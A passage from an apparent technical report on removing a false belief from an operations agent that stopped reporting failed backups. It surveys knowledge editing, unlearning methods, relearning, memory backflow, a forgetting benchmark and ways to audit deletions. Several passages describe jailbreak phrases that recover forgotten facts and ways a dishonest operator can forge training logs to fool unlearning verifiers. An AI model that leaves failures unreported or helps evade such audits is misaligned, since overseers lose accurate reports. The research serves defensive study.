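The zeros may partly reflect how the questions were chosen or scored. In 2023, MEMIT scored 21.2% on the same kind of question with GPT-2, a much older model. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, also point out that a RippleEdits question can depend on another fact that the model gets wrong. For example, a model that places a university in the wrong city will give the wrong city when asked where a graduate studied, even if the edit to that person's university worked.

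Cohen and colleagues tried to allow for this by testing only edits that worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND averaged between 38% and 66%. The researchers also read 200 wrong answers that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave after ROME edits. In most cases the edit had disturbed the related knowledge without correcting it. Only 20.5% of the wrong answers repeated the old answer, while 45% were non-answers such as "unknown" and 34.5% were new wrong answers or unrelated text.

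The same model beat ROME by 29 points on average when the researchers left its weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". The comparison is old, but it supports the engineer's simplest option, which is to write the new fact in a file that loads at the start of every session.

The rank-one formula suggests why it is so hard to update a belief's consequences along with the belief. It changes every other value by some multiple of the same vector, $v - Wk$. An edit from "suspended" to "running" can push other values towards or away from "running", but updating the reporting rule requires a different change. Later layers could in principle turn one change into the other, but the method doesn't ensure that they do.

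Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, observed errors of this kind after editing models to make Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. When asked what language he speaks, the edited models tended to answer "Syria". They also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", ignoring the "not". An edit about the backup check could fail in the same way if somebody asks which checks are not running.

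Qin and colleagues measured how far two facts depend on the same weights. For a fact $x$ and a related fact $y$, with questions $q_x$ and $q_y$ and answers $a_x$ and $a_y$, they calculated

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Each gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, lists how much a small change to each weight would alter the probability of that answer. The more similar the gradients, the better the edit carried over, with a correlation as high as 0.85. When a fact was edited in one language and tested in another, the similarity was close to zero and the edit mostly failed to carry over. The paper acknowledges that this is only a correlation, but the result fits the formula, since neither gradient similarity nor the formula depends on whether one fact logically follows from the other.

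The same closeness also affects facts that should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, compared five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the edits correctly updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and altered 64.7% of those that shouldn't have. Moderately close keys helped wanted changes spread, but very close keys could hinder them when the related facts needed different new values. Unwanted changes became more common the closer the keys were.

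One remedy is to edit the consequences explicitly. ChainEdit takes rules from Wikidata, such as that the US first lady is the president's spouse, and uses a language model to pick out those that hold generally. It then works out which facts follow from an edit and edits them all together. On Llama-3-8B, this raised MEMIT's score for logical generalisation from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0% because MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject badly. A modified version of MEMIT mostly avoided this drop.

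Huang and colleagues go further by planning the new values of the edited fact and its consequences together, with a penalty for disturbing nearby facts. Their method also rejects edits that seem likely to fail, which were 3.7% of requests in one test. With LLaMA3, it scored 72.1% on logical generalisation, against 63.1% for the best alternative. Every method in that comparison also edited the related facts, so these scores can't be compared with those of Park and colleagues.

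Wikidata has no rule linking a backup check to the reporting of failures. The engineer would have to write that consequence herself and find a way to turn it into an edit. ROME changes what a model associates with a subject, and its developers say they have not investigated other kinds of learned belief, such as logical ones. A habit of not reporting failed backups is quite different from the facts they tested it on.

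### Three ways to train an answer away

Unlearning starts from a forget set $D_F$, which contains questions $x$ with the answers $y$ that the model should no longer give. The oldest and simplest objective is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. The program adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. This objective has no minimum, since the logarithm can fall forever. Training therefore keeps pushing after the answer has become extremely unlikely, and the weights can drift far enough to damage other knowledge.

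Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning, whose probabilities are $p_{\text{ref}}$, and minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how quickly the push fades. If $\rho$ is the answer's current probability divided by its starting probability, each example has the same effect as in gradient ascent, multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was at the start.

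Wang and colleagues, whose work on medical agents supplied the reference counting described earlier, use a third objective for the agent's weights. They train the model to be uncertain, so that its answers to the forgotten questions resemble those of a network that has learned nothing:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}^{D_R} + \lambda_F T^2\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_F}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

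The first term is the ordinary training loss on a retain set $D_R$, which contains questions the model should still answer. In the second term, $p_{\theta_0}$ is the output distribution of a frozen copy with random weights, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's distribution is from it. The temperature $T$ flattens both distributions, and $\lambda_F$ sets the weight of forgetting relative to retention. In one set of trials, values of $\lambda_F$ below 0.5 removed too little, and values of 3 or more cut accuracy on unseen questions to 66%.

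None of these objectives teaches the model the right answer. An agent trained to be uncertain about whether to report failed backups might report only half of them. Uncertainty is a reasonable goal when somebody asks for a home address to be erased, but in the backup case the engineer also has to train the agent to report failures.

### Whether the information leaves the weights

The simplest way to test whether unlearning has removed an answer or only suppressed it is to reword the prompt. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that unlearning mainly trains a model to attend less to key words in a question. Adding phrases that emphasised those words recovered some of the supposedly unlearned knowledge without changing the weights. An agent's prompt could do this by accident. For example, if the unlearned belief was about backups, the prompt may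 still contain pages of notes and logs that mention them.

Rounding the weights can also undo unlearning. Operators often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantisation. Suppose weights are rounded to multiples of 0.1, and unlearning moves one weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so rounding erases the change. This is most likely with methods that change each weight only slightly to protect other knowledge. An engineer should therefore test the rounded model if the agent will run on it.

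The most common test is to train the unlearned model briefly on the forgotten material and see how fast it returns. A model that had never seen the material would also learn some of it, so the speed means little without comparing the two. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison, using Llama 2 and TOFU's fictional authors. Models unlearned by gradient ascent, by NPO or by training them to say "I don't know" quickly relearned the facts. A model unlearned with the paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as one retrained without those facts.

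A model can pass a question test almost perfectly and still fail when it is trained again on the data it was meant to forget (the forget set). In *BLADE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged how much the answers of unlearned models revealed, on a scale from 0 to 2. With the smallest forget set, gradient ascent scored 1.335, NPO scored 1.230, and BLADE, the proposed method, scored 0.010. But one pass of training over the forget set also hurt BLADE's results.

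That test is relevant even if the engineer never retrains the agent on the material she removed, because ordinary training can also bring it back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data containing none of the target facts tended to restore forgotten content, and attributed this largely to similar sentence structure. An operations agent that trains on its logs every week is in this position, because each week's log has much the same form as the last.

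*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined why erased knowledge can return, using networks that learn logical clauses. The researchers erased one clause, then trained the network on unrelated ones. The weights consistently moved along the line of the original erasure, and the erased clause could re-emerge. Random drift would not be so consistent, so the new training seems to have partly reversed the unlearning. These results don't show whether the same happens in large language models.

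Newer methods are designed to make unlearning last. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that existing methods mostly alter the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. Its method targets the minor components instead. In tests on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and dates, models treated this way recovered less of the forgotten knowledge after further training.

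*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports the best published figures here, using a method called JensUn. With 400 steps of unlearning, the model answered only 3% of the forgotten questions correctly, even after further training on unrelated data or on the retain set. None of the other methods tested withstood this further training, and neither did JensUn with its default of 200 steps. In a stronger test on three held-out topics, accuracy was 5% after 200 steps of relearning and 15% after 1,000. This is much slower than the recoveries described above, but the rise suggests that some of the knowledge remained in the weights. An agent that trains every week could exceed 1,000 steps.

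### Backflow between the weights and the memory store

An agent can also regain a deleted belief through the backflow that Wang and colleagues describe, which these tests leave out. Backflow can come from leftover memories or from the weights. If the engineer cleans only the text, a model whose weights still hold the suspension may mention it in a reply, and the agent may save that reply as a new note. Unlearning alone can also fail, because an old note left in place gets into the logs and then into the following week's training.

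Their method therefore blocks and removes the stored items before training the weights, so the training doesn't draw on the old memories. They tested it on a medical model with eight billion parameters. The table shows the results for 100 exam questions that the agent was supposed to forget. In the last column, 0.5 means an attacker can only guess which questions the model had seen.

| What they cleaned | Correct on forgotten questions | Correct on unseen questions | Attacker's score |
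|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning the memory alone made little difference to the answers, as one would expect if the weights held the same knowledge. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy on the forgotten questions came from training the weights. By comparison, gradient ascent and NPO left that accuracy at about 89% and 90%.

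Under the counterfactual standard, the agent should score about the same on the 100 forgotten questions as it would if it had never seen them. If they are as hard as the other unseen questions, that score would be about 90%. A score of 73% is then too low, and somebody who noticed the gap could guess which questions had been removed.

The forgotten questions may have been harder. For a second set of exam questions, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the agent's memory without the forgotten items, and that agent also scored 72% on the forgotten questions and about 90% on unseen ones. However, the paper reports the same figures for its own method in two tables, one labeled as 100 forgotten questions and the other as 1,000. At least one of the labels must be wrong, so this comparison can't establish whether the forgotten questions were harder.

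The tests also provide little evidence about how often backflow happens. In a case study by Wang and colleagues, cleaning only one side let the information return, but their main experiments compare scores after cleaning and don't follow the agent through later rounds of training.

Medical exam questions are a poor substitute for the belief about the backup check. A medical model's training data probably included each exam fact in many textbooks and articles, whereas the agent learned of the suspension from one message and its own repetitions of it. The exam answers are also true, so forgetting them only makes an agent less useful. The engineer needs to replace a false belief with a true one. Exam questions also test only a model's answers, while the agent's worst error was to do nothing when a backup failed.

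## How far each correction can be checked

After correcting the notes, the vector store, the summary, the rule and the weights, the engineer still needs evidence that the belief is gone. She can read what the agent has stored, question the agent, watch what it does when a backup fails, or check a record of how she made each deletion. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, similarly separates tests of a model's behaviour from tests of its parameters.

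Questioning the agent or observing its actions tests the whole system at once. If the agent says that the check is suspended, she learns that a copy of the belief survives, but not where it is stored. She can narrow the search by detaching the adapter or starting a session with an empty notes file. How much she can learn by reading the memory or a record of the deletion depends much more on the memory's format.

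| Format | What reading it can show | What a record of the deletion can show |
|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Whether any line states the belief | Which lines changed, and when |
| Vector store | Whether any entry states the belief, if she exports them all | Which entries the program deleted, but not whether their vectors remain on disk |
| Summaries and rules | Whether any entry states the belief, but not which ones came from it | Whether the program followed every link it had recorded |
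| Weights | Very little | Which data and procedure produced them |

### Reading what the agent has stored

The notes file is the easiest to check because the engineer can read every line. A word search gives weaker evidence, since it can't detect a paraphrase, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge of their test with planted strings.

To check the vector store, she should export the text of every entry, because a search returns only the closest matches. She would probably have a language model read 10,000 entries, so the check would be only as good as that model's judgement.

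Summaries and rules are text too, but reading them doesn't show where they came from. A reader can't tell from "failed backups need not be reported" that a check was suspended. Tracing the rule to its source requires a provenance graph, which is only as reliable as its recorded links. If the agent never recorded a link from the engineer's message to the rule, the rule could remain in memory even when the blocklist and source counts that Wang and colleagues use for medical agents are correct.

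Yao and colleagues treat everything the agent writes after reading an item as dependent on that item, to avoid missing any links. But when a line in the notes loads in every session, all the agent's later work counts as dependent on it.

With current tools, nobody can read a belief directly from an adapter's weights. The closest substitute is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model represents particular information. If a probe detects the suspension, the information is still there in some form, but the agent may not use it when deciding whether to report a failure. A probe can also miss the belief if the model holds it in a form the probe can't recognise.

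Two studies from 2026 looked inside models after a deletion, under unusually favourable conditions. In *Kathleen Remembers*, the researchers read the memory vector directly and found no trace of an erased fact, but they had designed that vector and knew how it stored each fact. In the study of networks that learn logical clauses, the researchers could follow an erased clause through the weights because they knew which clauses the networks had learned. Neither study gives the engineer a way to search a full-size language model for the status of one company's backup check.

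### Questioning the agent

BEMULA, a benchmark Xie and colleagues released in October 2026, shows how much work it takes to test an agent carefully by questioning it. It contains conversations between an assistant and 50 invented users, each lasting 5 to 36 sessions. The users make 135 requests to forget something, which fall into six kinds.

| Kind of request | Number | Example of what the user wants forgotten |
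|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A medical check-up in December 2024 |
| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study nursing and a favourite cycling trail |
| A whole category | 26 | Everything about the user's finances |
| An inference | 13 | How long the user has lived in her home, which she never stated |
| A period of time | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
| A replacement | 21 | Old restaurant preferences, now that the user prefers Italian |

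Each conversation has a control version in which small talk takes the place of the request and the assistant's reply. The researchers then ask 1,742 questions, each in a fresh session, so that the answers have to come from memory. The questions form five suites:

- **Retention** (224 questions) tests whether the system knows the target fact in the control version.
- **Efficacy** (224) tests whether it treats the fact as unavailable after the request, or gives the new value if the user asked for a replacement.
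- **Preservation** (150) tests whether it still knows facts that nobody asked it to forget.
- **Relearning** (114) tests whether it can learn a new fact of the same type.
- **Attack** (1,030) tries to extract the target fact through indirect questions, role play, jailbreak phrases, yes-or-no guesses and multi-step questions.

A system earns credit for forgetting a fact only if it knew the fact in the control version. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the system passes question $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the matching control question succeeded. The score for a suite $s$ is

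$$M(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i \in s} z_i\,c_i$$

where $|s|$ is the number of questions and $c_i$ is 1 for questions without a control. A language model graded the answers, and a human annotator agreed with it on 98 of 100 sampled items.

The researchers tested six memory systems and Full Context, a model that reread the whole conversation. The table shows the scores with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that produced the best overall result. Naive RAG is a plain vector store of past messages.

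| System | Retention | Efficacy | Preservation | Relearning | Attack | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Context | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 32.9% | 1 |
| Naive RAG | 72.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 11.8% | 0 |
| LangMem | 92.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 89.5% | 35.7% | 2 |
| Mem0 | 87.9% | 17.0% | 86.7% | 71.1% | 12.6% | 0 |
| A-MEM | 73.2% | 29.5% | 54.0% | 93.0% | 21.2% | 0 |
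| LightMem | 94.6% | 12.9% | 94.0% | 82.5% | 10.4% | 0 |
| SimpleMem | 90.6% | 17.9% | 84.7% | 90.4% | 20.0% | 1 |

LangMem's two passes out of 135 are the 1.5% mentioned earlier, the highest rate in the study. In 16 of the 19 combinations of system and model, no request passed. The scores for each suite are more informative than the pass rate, because a request passes only if the system gets every related question right, and there are about 15 of them on average. A system that got each one right 80% of the time, independently, would pass only about 3.5% of requests.

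Most of the systems had limited ways to act on a request. Naive RAG stores the request as one more message. SimpleMem never edits a note after writing it, and LightMem merges its entries only in a separate offline step. A-MEM can rewrite an old note but can't delete it. Mem0 can delete a fact, but only if its own model selects deletion while processing a message. LangMem can remove notes during a conversation, but only those it retrieves, and the researchers had to switch this feature on. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem's efficacy fell from 66.7% in the shortest conversations to 21.9% in the longest.

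Replacement looked nearly solved on the two stronger models, but simple attacks were often enough to bring back the old values. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 scored only 2.4% against indirect questions. Full Context's lowest score was 9.7%, against a jailbreak phrase telling the model to disregard earlier requests to forget. Under Full Context, the model could still read the fact and was only following an instruction not to use it.

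A system gets credit for withstanding an attack only if the same attack worked in the control version, so attack scores don't directly measure leaks. LangMem's score of 35.7% doesn't mean that the other 64.3% of attacks succeeded, because some may have failed in both versions. Xie and colleagues overlook this when they write that LangMem leaked the target in roughly two thirds of attacks. Preservation scores have a similar problem. LangMem scored only 20.0% with GPT-5.6-Luna, but it recalled only 50.4% of the target facts even in the control version, so it may never have stored many of the facts it seemed to lose.

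For the engineer, BEMULA's most important limit is that it never issues a delete command. The user asks in ordinary conversation, and the system has to recognise the request and act on it, which is the ability Xie and colleagues wanted to test. Their results therefore don't show what an operator could delete by hand. The engineer might do far better than Mem0 did by searching its store and removing the entries herself. She shouldn't assume the agent has forgotten the suspension just because she told it to.

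### How much a clean result proves

Suppose she asks 30 questions about the backup check and the agent never gives the old answer. If it had a probability $p$ of giving that answer each time, independently, the chance of 30 clean answers would be $(1-p)^{30}$. She can rule out any $p$ that would make such a run less than 5% likely. For $n$ clean answers, the highest rate she can't rule out is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

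With 30 questions, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 9.5%, so the agent might still give the old answer to nearly one such question in ten. She would need 299 clean answers to lower the limit to 1%.

The questions also have to be independent to count as separate trials. Yao and colleagues asked six questions in each of 30 episodes per set of tasks and found no leaks after replay. These 180 questions aren't independent, because an agent that still holds an item is likely to reveal it under more than one of them. With 30 episodes as the sample, the upper limit on the leak rate for each set is about 9.5% at 95% confidence.

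The limit applies only to the kinds of question she asked. Thirty direct questions don't show whether the belief would appear in role play, and even a wide range of questions can miss a belief that is still in the weights and would return with further training.

Questioning an agent can also raise false alarms. Yao and colleagues also ran their tests on agents that had never received the item. A language model judge still flagged leaks at a rate of 34%, so they stopped using the judge.

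By the same arithmetic, reading a sample of the vector store isn't enough. If the engineer reads 299 random entries out of 10,000 and finds no copy, about 100 copies could remain. A single message probably leaves far fewer than that. If it left three, a sample of this size would miss all of them about 91% of the time.

### Watching what the agent does

An agent can follow the rule about failed backups without stating it, so questioning the agent may not reveal the rule. The engineer can instead stage 30 failed backups in a test copy of the system and count how many the agent reports. If it reports all 30, the upper limit on its miss rate is again about 9.5%. At that rate, with one real failure a month, the agent would fail to report about one failure a year.

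She should vary the server, the time and the other notes in memory. Thirty copies of one situation may count as only one trial, especially if the model answers deterministically. To check the agent in live use, she needs a list of failures from the backup job itself, since the agent's log won't show which reports are missing.

Actions are harder to interpret when an agent without the belief would sometimes act the same way. In Yao and colleagues' test of a revoked preference, agents avoided the provider 35% of the time after one method of forgetting, compared with 32% for agents that had never had the preference. Distinguishing those rates at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 3,900 trials of each agent. The test had only 30 episodes, each in two orders, so it could detect a strong remaining influence but not a slight one. The backup rule is easier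 to test through actions because an agent without it should report nearly every failure, so even one unreported failure is a reason to investigate.

### Why weights and training logs can't prove unlearning

For weights, the remaining evidence is a record of their training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, by Anvith Thudi and three colleagues, explains why neither the weights alone nor an ordinary training log can prove that a model has unlearned something.

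At each small step of training, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can have the same average, so the resulting weights may not show which batch the program used. A pair of examples that would raise a weight by 2 and 4 raises it by 3, and so does a pair that would raise it by 1 and 5.

Training with an item and training without it can therefore produce the same weights. If unlearning an item only meant having weights that training without it could produce, a company could claim to have unlearned it without changing the model.

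The company could instead hand over a log containing the weights $w_t$ and the batch $x_t$ for every step. A verifier repeats each step using the update rule $g$ and accepts it if

$$\lVert w_{t+1} - g(w_t, x_t)\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for small numerical differences between computers, but a dishonest company can exploit it. The company has the true log, so it can replace each logged batch that contains the unwanted item with one that lacks the item but has nearly the same effect. The altered log then passes the check, even though the weights haven't changed.

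Large batches make this easier because their averages vary less. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance of the update from one example, and draw two batches of $b$ examples at random from the same source. Thudi and colleagues show that, when $b$ is large enough, the two updates lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}\right)^2$$

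With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 81% for batches of 1,000 and 98% for batches of 10,000. In an experiment with a small image classifier, some replacement batches of 1,000 differed in effect from the original by only about $10^{-6}$.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) reply in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that even such small errors reveal the forgery. They measured how much the results differ when someone repeats the same honest training step. Existing forgeries produced errors larger than these differences, often by several orders of magnitude, so a verifier who sets $\varepsilon$ at the level of ordinary numerical noise would catch them. A perfect forgery would pass this check. Suliman and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

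*The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a theoretical bound on the fraction of possible data that could serve as a forgery. The bound is $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$ is smaller and depends on the model and the data. If $d - r$ is 20 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the bound is $10^{-20}$. An accidental forgery is therefore very unlikely, but the bound doesn't rule out an attacker finding one by searching.

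*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a different attack, which leaves no numerical error to detect. A company retrains its model without the deleted examples, but wherever one would have appeared in a batch, it substitutes the most similar remaining example of the same class. Every step in the log is genuine, yet the model still learns much of what the deleted examples would have taught it.

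This attack also passes a common test in which people plant mislabelled examples in the training data, ask the company to delete them, and check whether the model still gives the planted answers. The attack works because the company can choose its training batches. Zhang and colleagues point out that training on the whole dataset at every step would remove that choice. A random order fixed by the verifier would presumably do the same.

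An honest operator can get the same result by accident, for instance by removing the engineer's message from the training logs but leaving the line about the suspension in the notes.

### Audits, proofs and protected hardware

Nobody can confirm a deletion from the weights or logs, so Thudi and colleagues argue that someone outside the company must be able to audit the procedure. Researchers have since tried to make such audits harder to cheat.

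One approach uses cryptographic proofs, which let a verifier confirm that a company ran a computation correctly without rerunning it. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) combines these proofs with hashes (short fingerprints of data) to show that the company updated the model as stated and has kept the deleted item out of the training set since the request. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues extend the approach from single examples to features and whole classes, without revealing the private data. They also propose defences against known forging attacks.

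Such proofs take a lot of computation. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes proofs of full retraining as impractical to generate, and warns that a company could still choose training batches that imitate the deleted data. Even a sound proof doesn't guarantee privacy. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), an attacker who can compare the original model with the updated one may be able to infer or reconstruct what the company deleted.

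An alternative is to run the unlearning procedure on protected hardware. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) uses Intel SGX, a sealed region of memory that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to tamper with. The system issues a signed statement identifying the program and data inside, and a remote user can check that statement. The paper doesn't cover attacks that divert the program while it runs.

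Simpler records can help with checking corrections to readable memory. The medical agents' memory system keeps a deletion log whose entries are chained together by hashes, so later tampering can be detected. The table compares what these records establish.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training log | Each update follows from the listed batch | Whether the company chose batches to imitate the deleted data |
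| Cryptographic proof | The stated procedure ran correctly and the listed item is absent | Paraphrases of the item, and whether the procedure removes enough |
| Protected hardware | A known program ran on known data | Mistakes in that program, and copies kept elsewhere |
| Chained deletion log | Nobody has altered the log unnoticed | Anything the system should have deleted but didn't |

None of these records covers paraphrases that nobody listed for deletion, which is the most serious gap in the backup example. A proof of absence covers only the exact item somebody named. "Ops has paused the overnight check on backups" has a different hash from the engineer's message, and changing one capital letter in her message would also change its hash. The company could prove that her message isn't in the training data while the adapter still learns from a paraphrase that the check is suspended.

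The engineer trains her own adapters, so she doesn't have to guard against a dishonest company. Her best evidence about the weights is the training data. Before training starts, she can read and search it for paraphrases of the suspension and for the nights of unreported failures. She should also save the list of files, the base model and the training settings, so that she can trace the agent's current adapter back to the logs she checked. If the company trained on old logs and then threw them away, she can only question the agent and stage more failed backups.
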